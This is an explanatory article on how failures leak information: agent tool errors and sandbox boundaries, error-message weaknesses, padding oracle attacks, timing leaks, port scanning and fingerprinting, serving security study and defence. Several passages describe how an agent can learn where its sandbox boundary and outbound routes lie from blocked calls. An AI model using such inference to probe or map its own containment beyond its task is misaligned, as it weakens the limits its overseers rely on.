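# How AI agents and attackers infer hidden infrastructure from tool failures and errors

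## What does a failed tool call reveal?

Inference from failure means working out a computer system's make-up, settings and defences from the way it rejects, delays or drops requests. For example, a refused request for a record may still reveal that the record exists, which database holds it, or that a filter blocked the request. Attackers have used such clues against websites and network services for decades. AI agents make the subject more important because they constantly encounter failures and use them to choose their next step.

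### Agents, tool calls and sandboxes

An agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading their results to decide what to do next. A tool call is one request from the agent to an outside program, such as a search, a database query or a shell command. In its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), NIST, the American standards agency, similarly defines an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software" that equips the model with tools.

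*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) describes how agents call tools. The model writes a tool call, but a client program runs it and appends the result to the conversation as a message. The next request to the model includes the whole history. A failed call follows the same sequence. Some protocols, including the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, let the client flag a result as an error. Apart from any such flag, the failure is only text in the transcript, and the model has to decide from that text whether to repeat the call, change it, try something else or report back to the user.

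The agent sees only a tool's response, not the event behind it. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) represents a tool call formally as four parts: the action *a*, the response *r*, the state of the world before the call, *S*, and the state after it, *S′*. A tool is "atomic" if *r* faithfully encodes the change from *S* to *S′*. Many real tools are not atomic. For example, a payment can go through but its confirmation get lost, so the agent sees a failure where there was a success. Inferring hidden infrastructure from a failure means reasoning from *r* back to *S*, so the inference can only be as reliable as the relationship between them.

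A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits the files, programs and networks a process can reach. The idea is much older than language models. NIST's *Sandbox* includes a definition from 2000 that gives the Java applet, a small program running inside a web page, as its example. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, documents a sandbox for the shell commands run by its coding agent, Claude Code. By default, the operating system lets those commands write only inside the working directory, and a proxy server outside the sandbox passes network traffic only to approved domains. Containment is a broader term for all the measures that keep an agent's effects within set limits. Anthropic describes the goal of containment measures in an agent's environment as "a hard boundary on what an agent can reach".

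When a sandbox blocks a file or connection, the agent sees some kind of failure, which reveals information about where the sandbox's boundary lies. That information may reach an outside attacker, an agent that an attacker has hijacked, or an agent doing its ordinary work. NIST's notice covers all three cases, since it lists both adversarial attacks and the behaviour of uncompromised models among the risks of agent systems.

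### Five kinds of failure signal

A failure signal is anything a caller can observe when a request fails. There are five kinds, and they differ considerably in how much they can reveal. Many of the recorded cases below come from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of recurring software flaws maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, particularly the entries *CWE-209* and *CWE-203*.

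1. Error text is a message in words. It is usually the richest signal, since it can name a file path, a piece of software or a database table outright. In one case that MITRE lists, malformed input to a login page produced an error containing the full path of a file on the server.
2. An error code is a short standard label. On the web, 503 means that a service is temporarily unavailable and 403 means that the server refuses the request. A code gives the class of the problem and little more, though even a 403 shows that something at the other end is checking permissions. Some codes are vaguer still: a command that ends with a non-zero exit code has failed, and the number alone often does not settle why.
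3. A timeout is the absence of any answer within the time the caller was prepared to wait. It is the poorest of the five, because so many different conditions produce it. Its length can matter, however. MITRE records a product that used a shorter timeout for usernames that did not exist than for real ones.
4. A delay is an answer that arrives, but sooner or later than comparable answers do. The contents may be identical. One virtual machine in MITRE's list let malicious websites find out whether particular files existed on a visitor's computer, purely from how long a certain function took to run.
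5. Partial output is an answer that breaks off or leaves something out. It can show how far a process got before it stopped. In one browser, an attacker could learn whether a file existed on the user's machine by checking whether a web page stopped loading at once. Partial output can also pass for success. As Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues point out, a service may carry out half of a compound request and still return the code for "all well".

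This sorting is based on what the caller observes, whereas Woo and colleagues sort errors by how the agent should respond. The agent should retry after a transient error, correct the request after a fixable one, and stop and tell the user after an unrecoverable one. Ambiguous errors, the remaining class, have no single correct response, and their examples include a missing file.

### One request, three answers

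Suppose an agent asks a file tool to read a document called "budget" in a directory called "finance" on one of a company's Linux machines. The tool might return "no such file", "permission denied", or nothing at all.

"No such file" suggests that the document is not there. According to *open(2)*, the Linux manual page for opening files, the same error appears when a directory in the path does not exist or is a dangling symbolic link, a shortcut whose target is missing. So there may be no "finance" directory either. The agent may also have the name slightly wrong. A sandbox can have its own file tree, so the document may exist on the host machine where the agent can't see it. Some services also deliberately return this error for things the caller isn't allowed to know about.

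"Permission denied" is easier to over-interpret. It does not prove that the budget exists or that somebody has protected it. To reach a file, Linux has to pass through each directory on the path, and it returns the same error if the caller lacks permission to search any one of them. A caller who can't search "finance" therefore learns nothing about what is inside. The error shows only that some access rule applies along the path. If the agent had asked to create the file rather than read it, the file might not even exist, because the manual page says the error can also occur when a file did not exist yet and the caller may not write to its directory.

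The timing of a denial can be informative. On certain network file systems, a program can open a file successfully but get "permission denied" when it tries to read it, because the local machine checks permissions when the program opens the file, while the remote server translates user identities only when the program reads it. This sequence hints that the file is on another machine, which the caller hadn't been told.

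Silence has the most possible explanations. A filter may be dropping the request without reply, the server may be overloaded, or a cable, disk or program may have failed. The call can also hang when nothing is blocked or broken. If "budget" is a named pipe, a special file through which two programs pass data, an attempt to open it will wait until another program opens the other end. The request may also have taken effect even though no reply came back. This hardly matters for a read, but if the agent had asked for a change, it might have gone through.

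Bayes' rule states how far a signal should move the caller between two explanations. For explanations *H₁* and *H₂* and a signal *e*:

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid e)}{P(H_2 \mid e)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(e \mid H_1)}{P(e \mid H_2)}$$

The last fraction determines how much the caller's opinion should change. If both explanations would produce the signal equally often, the fraction equals one and the opinion should stay the same. Suppose an agent begins with a 20% chance that a filter is responsible, 50% for an overloaded server and 30% for a fault, and that all three would certainly produce silence. Silence then rules out normal operation but leaves the relative odds of the three unchanged. If the agent asks again an hour later, a filter would certainly still be there, while the overload has a 20% chance of having lasted that long and the fault a 50% chance. A second silence raises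 the filter to about 44% and the fault to 33%, and lowers the overload to 22%. The filter is now the most likely explanation, though its probability is still below 50%.

These numbers are made up, but they show why a single failure is rarely conclusive but a series can be. They also show how a uniform error, the same response given for several different causes, helps a defender. It keeps that last fraction at one, at least as far as the response itself goes.

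### Messages that leak and messages that differ

MITRE's two entries describe separate weaknesses, and people easily run them together.

In CWE-209, the error message itself contains sensitive information. In one of MITRE's examples, a program that cannot connect to its database prints the location of the configuration file that holds its credentials, so anyone who triggers the error learns which file to target. Other messages expose the structure of a database query, including table and column names, and MITRE lists a mail server that revealed a password. MITRE distinguishes messages written by the program itself from messages produced by its environment, such as a programming language's interpreter. The programmer does not directly control the wording of the second kind. A shell tool that returns everything a command prints to an agent will pass on both kinds.

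CWE-203 covers responses that differ in a way that depends on something hidden, even if no single message contains anything sensitive. MITRE's standard example is a login page that replies either "unknown username" or "incorrect password". Each message is harmless by itself and useful to an honest user, but an attacker can try usernames until the reply changes to "incorrect password", which shows that the username is valid. MITRE's fix is to use the same error message in both cases. Identical wording is not always enough, though, because several of the products in the entry revealed information through timing, including one that sent its error immediately when the user did not exist.

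In practice, the two weaknesses differ in how reviewers find them. A reviewer can spot CWE-209 by reading a single message, and MITRE rates automated tools as moderately effective at finding it, since they can search for patterns such as path names. To find CWE-203, a reviewer must compare two responses and know what hidden fact separates the two cases. A single reply can have both weaknesses. MITRE gives the example of a program that looks up a file for each username and, if there is none, prints an error with the file's full path. The error leaks the path, which is CWE-209, and it appears for only some usernames, which is the kind of discrepancy CWE-203 describes.

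Error handling has recently gained prominence in web security. OWASP, a non-profit foundation, periodically publishes a list of the ten most critical risks to web applications. In the latest edition, OWASP (2025) added "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions" in tenth place. The category covers 24 CWE entries on improper error handling, logical errors and "failing open", which means granting access when a check breaks down. MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A10:2025* includes CWE-209, which covers error messages containing sensitive information, but not CWE-203, which covers observable differences between responses. OWASP's 2004 and 2007 lists each had a category for improper error handling, and MITRE files both weaknesses under each of those. A developer who works only from the new category will look for messages that reveal too much, but may never compare two messages that each look harmless.

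### Probing, oracles, side channels and fingerprinting

Four more terms come from computer security, and they answer different questions about the same episode.

Probing means sending requests in order to learn from the responses. Only its purpose sets it apart from ordinary use. An agent that asks for a missing file because it needs the file may send exactly the same request as one that is trying to map the directory.

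An oracle is a system whose answers to chosen queries depend on a secret, even if each answer is only yes or no. The term comes from theoretical computer science, where it means an imaginary black box that solves any instance of a given problem in a single step. The login page with two replies is an oracle for usernames. The best-known examples in cryptography are padding oracles, where error messages about the format of an encrypted message can let an attacker recover its contents.

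A side channel is an unintended route by which a system reveals information. NIST's definition of *side channel* includes a program's running time and memory use, and physical effects such as variations in power consumption. Oracles and side channels often occur together, but neither requires the other. The login page is an oracle without a side channel, because the wording of its error messages reveals which usernames are real. If its owner makes the wording identical but real usernames still take longer to reject, the page remains an oracle, with response time as the side channel.

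Fingerprinting is identifying a system's type, version or configuration from its behavior, rather than extracting a secret it holds. MITRE records a product whose unusual changes to standard network error messages revealed that it was in use. Fingerprinting can draw on any of the five failure signals. It often comes before more targeted queries, because a caller who knows what software is running also knows which of its failures are informative.

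An oracle can be useful even if it is unreliable. If its responses match the truth even slightly more often than chance, a caller who can repeat the question thousands of times can average out the noise, though a single response is of little use.

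## How can an error message that says only yes or no give away a whole secret?

Cryptographers have studied oracles more closely than anyone else, and they can count how many answers an attacker needs, which is often surprisingly few. An attacker can read an entire encrypted message using a server that reveals only whether a message was well formed, by choosing each question based on the earlier answers. The attacker never obtains the key, because the server already has it and uses it to answer each question.

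Most of these attacks exploit padding. Encryption schemes usually need input of a fixed size, so software fills out shorter messages with padding in a prescribed format. After decrypting the ciphertext (the scrambled message) into plaintext (the readable one), the receiver checks the padding's format and removes it. If the format is wrong, the receiver has to handle the error, and an attacker may be able to observe how it does so.

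### RSA: from a million questions to a thousand

In RSA, a widely used public-key cipher, anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. RSA treats the message as a large number *m* and works with remainders after division by a public number *n*, the modulus. This lets an attacker who has the ciphertext of *m* make a ciphertext of *m* × *s*, for any multiplier *s*, without knowing *m*.

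In the 1990s the usual padding format for RSA was PKCS #1. A correctly padded block starts with the byte values 0 and 2, continues with at least eight non-zero filler bytes, and has a zero byte before the message proper. Bleichenbacher (1998), in *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS*, considered a server that returns an error when a decrypted block breaks this format and carries on when it doesn't. The attacker intercepts a ciphertext, multiplies the hidden message by various values of *s*, and submits the results. Most of them fail. When one passes, its first two bytes must be 0 and 2, which puts the product in a narrow band:

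$$2B \le (m \cdot s) \bmod n < 3B$$

Here *B* is 2 to the power 8(*k* − 2), where *k* is the length of the modulus in bytes. At common key lengths, only about one number in 65,000 falls in this band. Since the attacker knows *s*, a passed check restricts *m* to a set of intervals. Each further passed check gives another set, and *m* must lie in all of them, so eventually only one number remains.

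Bleichenbacher estimated that this would take about 2^20 queries, or roughly a million, for a 1,024-bit key. By his formula, finding the first three products that pass takes about 1.09 million attempts. The rest takes only about 11,000, because the attacker by then knows enough about *m* to choose multipliers with a good chance of passing. His experiments, run against an oracle he had written himself, took between 300,000 and 2 million queries. Real servers had the flaw too. The programmer Hal Finney checked three servers for SSL, the protocol that then protected web traffic. One verified only the padding format. Another checked more but returned different alerts for different faults, so the attack would still have worked. Only the third revealed nothing through its alerts.

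Bleichenbacher showed that an attacker needs only one bit of information about each chosen ciphertext to attack RSA, and that ordinary error handling reveals that bit. Plain RSA was already known to fail if an attacker could get chosen ciphertexts decrypted in full, but many people considered this weakness theoretical because no sensible system offers such a service.

Version 2.0 of PKCS #1 introduced a new padding scheme, OAEP, to counter the attack. Manger (2001), in *A Chosen Ciphertext Attack on RSA Optimal Asymmetric Encryption Padding (OAEP)*, found that a careless implementation of OAEP would be far easier to break than the old scheme. Decryption under OAEP can fail early, because the decrypted number is too large, or later, because an integrity check fails. An attacker who can distinguish these failures learns whether a chosen multiple of *m* lies below a fixed boundary. With well-chosen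 multipliers, most replies eliminate about half of the remaining candidates. The attack takes about 1,100 queries for a 1,024-bit key and 2,200 for a 2,048-bit key.

The standard already required both failures to produce the same error message, but Manger thought many implementations would still be vulnerable. A misspelt word or a stray full stop in one message would be enough to tell the failures apart. The system's logs might record the detailed cause, and more people can usually read the logs than the private key. An attacker could also request an unsupported option that causes an error only in the later stage. The later stage also takes extra time, which the attacker can increase by attaching a very long parameter. Manger wrote that with 10 megabytes, the delay would be long enough to time with a wristwatch.

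### Block ciphers: one byte at a time

Software encrypts bulk data with block ciphers, which scramble fixed-size blocks, now usually 16 bytes, under a key that both sides share. In a common arrangement called CBC mode, the receiver decrypts each block and then combines the result with the previous ciphertext block using exclusive or, which flips each bit of the result where the ciphertext block has a 1. An attacker who flips a bit in the previous ciphertext block therefore flips the corresponding bit of the plaintext, without knowing its value.

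Under the usual padding rule for CBC, a sender who needs *n* more bytes to fill the last block adds *n* bytes that each have the value *n*. A valid message therefore ends in 1, or 2 2, or 3 3 3, and so on. In *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding*, Vaudenay (2002) worked out what an attacker can do with an oracle that reveals only whether the padding is valid.

To find the last byte of a block, the attacker varies the last byte of the block before it until the receiver accepts the padding. The plaintext then most likely ends in 1, and a few more queries can rule out the longer patterns. The attacker knows which change produced the 1 and can calculate the original byte from it. The attacker can then set that byte to 2 and vary the byte before it until the block ends in 2 2, which reveals that byte too. The attacker repeats this for each earlier byte, back to the start of the block.

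A byte has 256 possible values, so each search takes about 128 attempts on average. Vaudenay's formula for a whole block is *bW*/2, where *b* is the number of bytes in the block and *W* is the number of values a byte can have. That gives 1,024 queries for the eight-byte blocks in his example and 2,048 for a 16-byte block. The attack takes far fewer attempts than trying every possible block because the oracle lets the attacker confirm each byte separately. Without that confirmation, the possibilities for each byte multiply, giving 2^128, or about 3.4 × 10^38, possible 16-byte blocks.

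Changing the padding rule rarely helps. In *Side-Channel Attacks on Symmetric Encryption Schemes* (2002), Black and Urtubia examined eight padding schemes for CBC and found that only two kept messages fully confidential against such an oracle. They attributed the weakness to the attacker's ability to change a ciphertext predictably, and argued for authenticated encryption, which lets the receiver detect altered messages.

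The attack doesn't require the receiver to send an error message. In IPsec, a protocol for protecting network connections, the receiver discards a message with invalid padding and only logs the error. Vaudenay thought it reasonable to assume that an attacker could still get one bit of information from this silence. TLS 1.0, the successor to SSL, was harder to attack because the first padding error ended the session. Vaudenay called this a "bomb oracle". An attacker with only one session has a 1 in 256 chance of guessing the last byte of a block and a 1 in 65,536 chance of guessing the last two. This protection weakens if the same secret is sent again in the next session.

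### Why the cost depends on what "yes" means

Bleichenbacher's attack was too slow on smartcards and similar devices because they perform RSA operations slowly. In *Efficient Padding Oracle Attacks on Cryptographic Hardware* (2012), Bardou, Focardi and colleagues reduced the mean number of queries for a 1,024-bit key from 215,982 to 49,001, and the median from 163,183 to 14,501. The original attack's mean of 215,982 is well below a million partly because the target messages already had valid padding, so the first search was unnecessary, and partly because Bleichenbacher's formula overestimates the average.

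Some of the improvement came from an earlier technique by Klima, Pokorny and Rosa, which searches several intervals in parallel and on its own lowered the mean to 113,667. Bardou and colleagues added the idea of dividing the hidden message as well as multiplying it. If certain fractions of the message also pass the check, the attacker learns that the message is divisible by the denominator. That narrows the starting interval and rules out many multipliers in advance. The mean and median differ widely because a minority of unlucky runs still took much longer than the rest.

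The exact check mattered even more than the algorithm. Some devices accepted any block that began with 0 and 2, and against that check the improved attack needed only 9,374 queries on average. Against a check that also required well-formed filler and a message of one exact length, it needed about 18 million. Both checks return only yes or no, but the strict one returns yes much less often, and most of the attack's queries are attempts to get a yes. Bardou and colleagues demonstrated their attacks on commercial security tokens, smartcards and the Estonian electronic identity card.

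### Reading the same fact from a clock

After checking the padding, TLS checked each message's message authentication code (MAC), a short tag computed from the message and a secret key, which shows whether anyone has altered the message. Early versions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, skipped the MAC check when the padding was invalid, so the error arrived sooner. Canvel and colleagues used that timing difference to build a padding oracle. They got around the "bomb" by spreading the attack over many sessions, assuming that the same plaintext, such as a password, appeared in the same place in each.

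The designers of TLS responded by requiring the receiver to send the same error message for both faults and to check the MAC even when the padding was bad. But if the padding is invalid, the receiver cannot determine where the message ends, or therefore which bytes to check. The specifications for TLS 1.1 and 1.2 recommended checking the MAC as if there were no padding. They acknowledged that this left "a small timing channel", but the designers did not believe that anyone could exploit it.

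AlFardan and Paterson (2013) showed in *Lucky Thirteen* that an attacker can detect valid padding by timing the error message, even when its content is always the same. The algorithm behind the MAC processes data in 64-byte chunks and adds its own filler, so a 56-byte message takes one more step than a 55-byte message. TLS adds 13 bytes of header information before computing the MAC, which gives the paper its title. With those 13 bytes and a common MAC length, the attacker can construct a message that leaves at most 55 bytes for the MAC to process if it has two or more bytes of valid padding, and 56 or 57 bytes otherwise. The error message arrives a fraction of a microsecond earlier in the first case.

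This is a much worse oracle than the one Vaudenay assumed. The timing difference appears only when two bytes are both right, so the first search has up to 65,536 candidates instead of 256. Network noise hides the difference in any single measurement, so the attacker has to time each candidate about 128 times. That takes about 8.4 million sessions, which AlFardan and Paterson estimated would take 64 hours on their equipment. They did not run this full attack against TLS, but they did recover single bytes from TLS and pairs of bytes from DTLS, a related protocol in which errors need not end the session. They ran all their experiments on a local network. They expected the TLS attack to fail, or to need a very large number of sessions, if the attacker was more than a couple of network hops from the server.

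OpenSSL's developers then rewrote the padding check so that it always read and compared the same bytes and took the same time. But the new code no longer checked whether a message was long enough to contain both a MAC and padding, according to OpenSSL's advisory on the flaw, CVE-2016-2107 (OpenSSL, 2016). As a result, certain malformed messages caused a different alert. Juraj Somorovsky, who found the flaw with an automated testing tool, wrote in *Curious padding oracle in OpenSSL* (2016) that the fix had replaced a complex timing attack with a more severe, direct oracle, which remained in the library for more than three years.

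The flaw affected only the code that used processors' built-in encryption instructions. Somorovsky considered it very hard to exploit because the attacker would have to intercept the victim's traffic and control part of what the victim sent. He concluded that developers also need to send servers invalid messages and compare the replies, because a server can handle every valid message correctly and still have this flaw. He had found a similar problem in another library, MatrixSSL, where a faulty fix for Lucky Thirteen let the program read beyond the end of a buffer.

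### How much can a series of answers reveal?

There is a general limit on all these attacks. If a system has *k* distinguishable answers and the attacker makes *n* queries, there are at most *k*^*n* possible sequences of answers. Two secrets that produce the same sequence look the same to the attacker, so the attacker can separate at most *k*^*n* secrets. In bits, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, this becomes:

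$$\text{information revealed} \le n \cdot \log_2 k$$

The limit holds however cleverly the attacker chooses the questions. But *k* must count every outcome the attacker can tell apart, so a server with a single error message and two recognisable response times has a *k* of 2.

Recovering a secret of 128 random bits with certainty takes at least 128 yes-or-no queries. How close an attacker gets to this minimum depends on the oracle. Suppose a player has to guess a number chosen at random from 1 to 1,024. If the reply to a wrong guess is "too high" or "too low", the player can guess near the middle of the remaining range each time. This cuts the candidates to at most 512, then 256, and so on, until the player knows the number after ten guesses. If the reply is only "wrong", each wrong guess eliminates one candidate, and finding the number takes about 512 guesses on average. The first "wrong"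 gives the player about 0.0014 bits of information. A correct guess gives ten bits, but it is so unlikely that the expected information from the first guess is only about 0.011 bits.

A yes-or-no question reveals the most when both answers are equally likely. Manger's attack comes close to this, since most replies halve the range. So does an example in *Practical Padding Oracle Attacks on RSA* (Focardi, 2012), in which an imaginary farm accepts encrypted orders only for even numbers of eggs. Each reply reveals only whether a number is odd or even, but by repeatedly doubling the hidden number, the attacker recovers a whole 1,024-bit block in 1,023 queries. In Vaudenay's attack, each "wrong" reply rules out only one of a byte's 256 possible values. The attack is still practical because the attacker works out a block's sixteen bytes one at a time instead of guessing them all at once.

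| Oracle | What an answer shows | Size of secret | Queries | Queries per bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focardi | Whether a number is odd or even | 1,024 bits | 1,023 | 1 |
| Manger | Whether a number is below a boundary | 1,024 bits | about 1,100 | 1.1 |
| Vaudenay | Whether block-cipher padding is valid | 128 bits | 2,048 on average | 16 |
| Bleichenbacher, as improved by Bardou and colleagues | Whether RSA padding is valid | 1,024 bits | 49,001 on average | 48 |
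| Bleichenbacher, original method | Whether RSA padding is valid | 1,024 bits | 215,982 on average | 211 |

Real encryption has a counterpart to the "wrong"-only game over a whole block. One padding scheme that Black and Urtubia examined adds a single 1 bit and then as many 0 bits as necessary. Under this rule, every block is valid except one made entirely of zeros, and to produce that block the attacker has to guess the complete plaintext correctly. For a random 16-byte block that takes about 2^127 attempts, which is infeasible. But if the attacker has a shortlist of candidates, such as standard greetings or document headers, they can use the same oracle to find the right one in a handful of queries.

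An attacker can also learn faster by seeing each answer before choosing the next question. In the high-or-low game, ten guesses are enough only because the player hears each reply before choosing the next number. A player who had to write down every guess in advance would need hundreds to be sure of the answer. *Quantitative Information Flow Under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* treats the relationship between adaptive and non-adaptive attackers as one of the two important issues in measuring leaks. An AI agent that reads each tool result before making its next call is adaptive by default.

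### Measuring a leak by the attacker's next guess

Quantitative information flow, the field that measures how much secret data affects what an observer can see, long relied on Shannon entropy, the standard measure of average uncertainty. Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, objected that a secret can have high Shannon entropy and still be easy to guess. He proposed starting from vulnerability, the probability that an attacker guesses the secret *X* correctly in one try. Min-entropy expresses this probability in bits:

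$$V(X) = \max_x P(X = x), \qquad H_\infty(X) = \log_2 \frac{1}{V(X)}$$

The leak is the amount by which min-entropy falls once the attacker has seen the system's output.

Two programs with a random 128-bit secret show how Shannon's measure of leakage differs from Smith's. The first prints the whole secret if it is divisible by eight and prints "1" otherwise. The second always prints the last 17 bits. By Shannon's measure they leak about the same amount, 16.2 and 17 bits. But an attacker who sees the first program's output can work out the secret one time in eight, while the chance of guessing it from the second program's output is 2^−111. By Smith's measure, the first program leaks about 125 bits and the second leaks 17.

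The limit of *n* · log₂ *k* bits holds for this measure too. Each possible sequence of answers adds at most *V*(*X*) to the attacker's chance of a correct guess, and there are at most *k*^*n* sequences, so the chance after seeing the answers is at most *k*^*n* times *V*(*X*). Smith's measure assumes that the attacker knows beforehand how likely each secret is and gets only one guess, so it poorly measures the risk from an attacker who can try a thousand passwords.

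Köpf and Smith (2010), in *Vulnerability bounds and leakage resilience of blinded cryptography under timing attacks*, applied the measure to response times. They studied systems with blinding, which randomises each input before the secret key is applied, so that the attacker's choice of message no longer influences the timing. A system can add bucketing, which delays every response until one of a few fixed times. With both, the attacker learns nothing from the order of the response times, only from the number of responses in each bucket. For *k* buckets and *n* measurements, there are at most (*n* + 1)^(*k* − 1) possible sets of counts. Five buckets and a million measurements therefore leak less than 80 bits, whereas the general limit would allow more than 2.3 million. Without blinding, only the general limit applies, because the attacker's choice of message can affect each response time.

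Köpf and Smith's bounds are tighter than earlier ones. According to *An Evaluation of Bucketing in Systems* (2018), their work also showed that a semantically secure cryptosystem remains so when bucketing limits the timing channel. Semantic security means, roughly, that a ciphertext reveals nothing useful about the message. The guarantee covers only what the model includes, so it would not cover a different error message or a sixth response time that appears only under heavy load.

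*Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit* (Askarov, Hunt, Sabelfeld and Sands, 2008) describes a leak that needs no error message. A program could count upwards, print each number, and hang when it reaches the secret, so that the last number on the screen gives the secret away. Many tools that check programs for leaks ignore whether a program halts, on the reasoning that this reveals at most one bit. That limit holds for a program that produces a single result at the end, but one that prints as it runs can reveal much more.

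They also proved that an attacker can do no better than this kind of brute-force search if the program passes such a check, meaning that the secret affects only where its output stops. As in the "wrong"-only game, each printed number eliminates one candidate, so the attacker learns a ten-bit secret after at most 1,024 numbers. For long, uniformly random secrets, a feasible amount of output gives the attacker a negligible advantage. The proof covers attackers who see only the output and whether more of it appears. An attacker who can also time the output may learn more.

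### Noise and repeated attempts

Real measurements contain errors, and errors reduce what each answer is worth. If an oracle gives the right yes-or-no answer with probability *p*, and errs equally often in both directions, each answer carries at most this many bits:

$$1 + p \log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

AlFardan and Paterson tried to tell which of two known messages a TLS server had processed, and from a single timing they were right 75.6% of the time. By the formula, an answer that reliable carries about a fifth of a bit, so the high-or-low game would take at least about fifty replies instead of ten. This would slow an attacker but provide little protection.

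Repeating the measurement recovers much of the accuracy lost to noise. The same test was right 95.1% of the time with 16 timings, 98.3% with 32, and every time with 128. If the errors had been independent, a majority of 16 timings should have been right about 98.5% of the time, so some of the disturbance probably persisted from one measurement to the next. Repetition can only average out errors that vary between attempts. If a busy server slows down every request for an hour, sending a thousand requests during that hour won't remove the error.

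When measurement errors are independent, the random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements, so an attacker facing twice as much noise needs about four times as many. This helps explain why AlFardan and Paterson found random delays "surprisingly ineffective" as a countermeasure. The delays make each answer less reliable but don't remove the difference between the averages.

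Repetition works only if the secret stays the same and the system keeps answering. Backes and Köpf point out that a system may limit the number of measurements, for example by limiting how often it reuses a session key, and that any estimate of its vulnerability must account for this. Under the general limit, if a system stops after ten yes-or-no answers, an attacker's chance of guessing a random 128-bit key in one try rises from 2^−128 to at most 2^−118, which is still negligible.

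The same ten answers could single out one of 1,024 possible configurations. Most facts about hidden infrastructure are similarly small secrets. Whether a certain machine exists is at most one bit of information, and which of eight database products a company uses is three bits. A cap on attempts that easily protects an encryption key may do nothing to protect these facts.

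## How are hidden networks, cloud services and sandboxes recognised by the way they fail?

Someone mapping a system wants to know which machines a request passes through, which programs answer, what software is running and which accounts exist. A few replies can establish each of these small facts. Operators often supply the replies on purpose, because they need error messages to find faults in their own networks.

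### Paths and ports

The Internet Control Message Protocol (ICMP) is the internet's standard way of reporting that a packet, a small unit of data, did not get through. *RFC 792* (1981), a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), defines the protocol and its messages, including "destination unreachable" and "time exceeded". Traceroute, a diagnostic program that Van Jacobson wrote in 1987, uses these errors to map the path that packets take through a network.

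Every packet carries a counter called its time to live, which each router lowers by one. The router that brings it to zero discards the packet, so that misrouted packets don't circulate for ever, and sends a "time exceeded" error back to the sender. Traceroute deliberately sends packets whose counters are too low to reach the destination. A packet with a counter of one expires at the first router, and the error arrives from that router's address. A packet with a counter of two expires at the second router, and so on. The delay before each error gives the round-trip time to that router. In a common version, the program addresses its packets to a port number that is probably unused, so the destination itself returns "port unreachable", which marks the end of the path.

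The type of error shows roughly where it came from. Under RFC 792, routers along the way report that a network or host is unreachable, while the destination itself reports that a port is inactive. A "port unreachable" error therefore confirms that the destination exists and packets can reach it.

The resulting map can be incomplete or wrong. Some routers send no ICMP errors and leave a gap in the list, although the gap still reveals that a router is there if later routers reply. Successive packets can also take different routes, so the list may join pieces of two paths into one that no packet followed.

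Port scanning applies the same approach to a single machine. A port is a numbered address at which a program can wait for traffic. To connect over TCP, the protocol behind most internet services, a client first sends a short opening request. *Port Scanning Techniques*, part of the manual for the widely used scanner Nmap, explains how to interpret the response. An acceptance means a program is listening and the port is open, while a refusal, called a reset, means nothing is listening and the port is closed. If several attempts get no reply, Nmap labels the port "filtered", on the assumption that a firewall or something similar is discarding the traffic. Certain ICMP errors lead to the same label.

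A refusal is usually more informative than silence, because it shows that something at that address is running and reachable. But the meaning of silence depends on the protocol. UDP, a simpler alternative to TCP, has no opening exchange, so a program can ignore a packet it doesn't recognise. An open UDP port may therefore be silent, while a closed one normally triggers a "port unreachable" message.

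| Response | TCP port | UDP port |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance or ordinary reply | Open | Open |
| Refusal | Closed | Closed |
| Silence | Filtered | Open or filtered |

These labels also depend on where the caller is. Nmap's *Port Scanning Basics* gives the example of a port that looks open from the target's own network but filtered from across the internet, even at the same time and with the same settings. An agent that finds a port filtered from inside a sandbox learns something about the route out of the sandbox, but perhaps nothing about the target machine. A refusal may not come from the target either, since some firewalls send resets on behalf of the machines behind them.

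### How malformed messages identify software

Two programs that implement the same standard must handle valid messages compatibly to communicate, but they can differ much more in how they handle invalid ones. If a message is both too long and out of order, one program may check the length first and another the order, so they return different errors. A third may close the connection without returning an error. Ordinary users never send such messages, so these differences can last for years.

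TLS leaves particular room for implementations to differ. Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *A Messy State of the Union* that a TLS program must support several protocol versions, extensions, authentication modes and key exchange methods, and that each combination may require a different sequence of messages. Programmers have to merge all these sequences into one program, and they don't all do it the same way.

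Walz and Sikora, in *Exploiting Dissent*, used the disagreements to look for bugs. They generated large numbers of mostly valid TLS messages and compared how different implementations responded. Nearly every program rejects random bytes at the first check, but a message with a single fault can reach the checks on which programs differ. A disagreement suggests to a tester that at least one program is wrong, and it also lets someone trying to identify a server tell one product from another.

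Automata learning does this systematically. It treats a program as a set of internal states, such as "waiting for a greeting" or "connection established", and infers the states from the replies alone. Dana Angluin's *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (1987) introduced the classic algorithm, L\*. It compares how the program replies to the same further messages after two different sequences of messages. If the replies differ, the two sequences must have left the program in different states. If no further messages would produce a difference, the learner can treat the two states as one.

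For example, a file service might accept two requests, "log in" and "read". For each test, the learner opens a new session, sends a short sequence of requests and then sends one more.

| History | Reply to "log in" | Reply to "read" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Accepted | Refused |
| Log in | Refused | Accepted |
| Read | Accepted | Refused |
| Log in, log in | Refused | Accepted |
| Log in, read | Refused | Accepted |

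The rows contain only two patterns, so the learner proposes a model with two states, logged out and logged in. Refusals are as useful as acceptances here, because if the service accepted every request, all the rows would match and the learner would find only one state.

L\* then has to check the proposal. Angluin assumed a teacher who either confirms the model or supplies a counterexample, a sequence of messages to which the model and the program respond differently. Suppose the service locks a session after three refused reads. None of the ten tests in the table includes three refused reads. Three reads followed by a login would expose the lock, and L\* would then extend the model to five states: logged out with zero, one or two refusals, logged in, and locked. For a program with *n* states, L\* makes at most *n* − 1 wrong proposals, and the number of tests grows only polynomially with *n*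 and the length of the longest counterexample.

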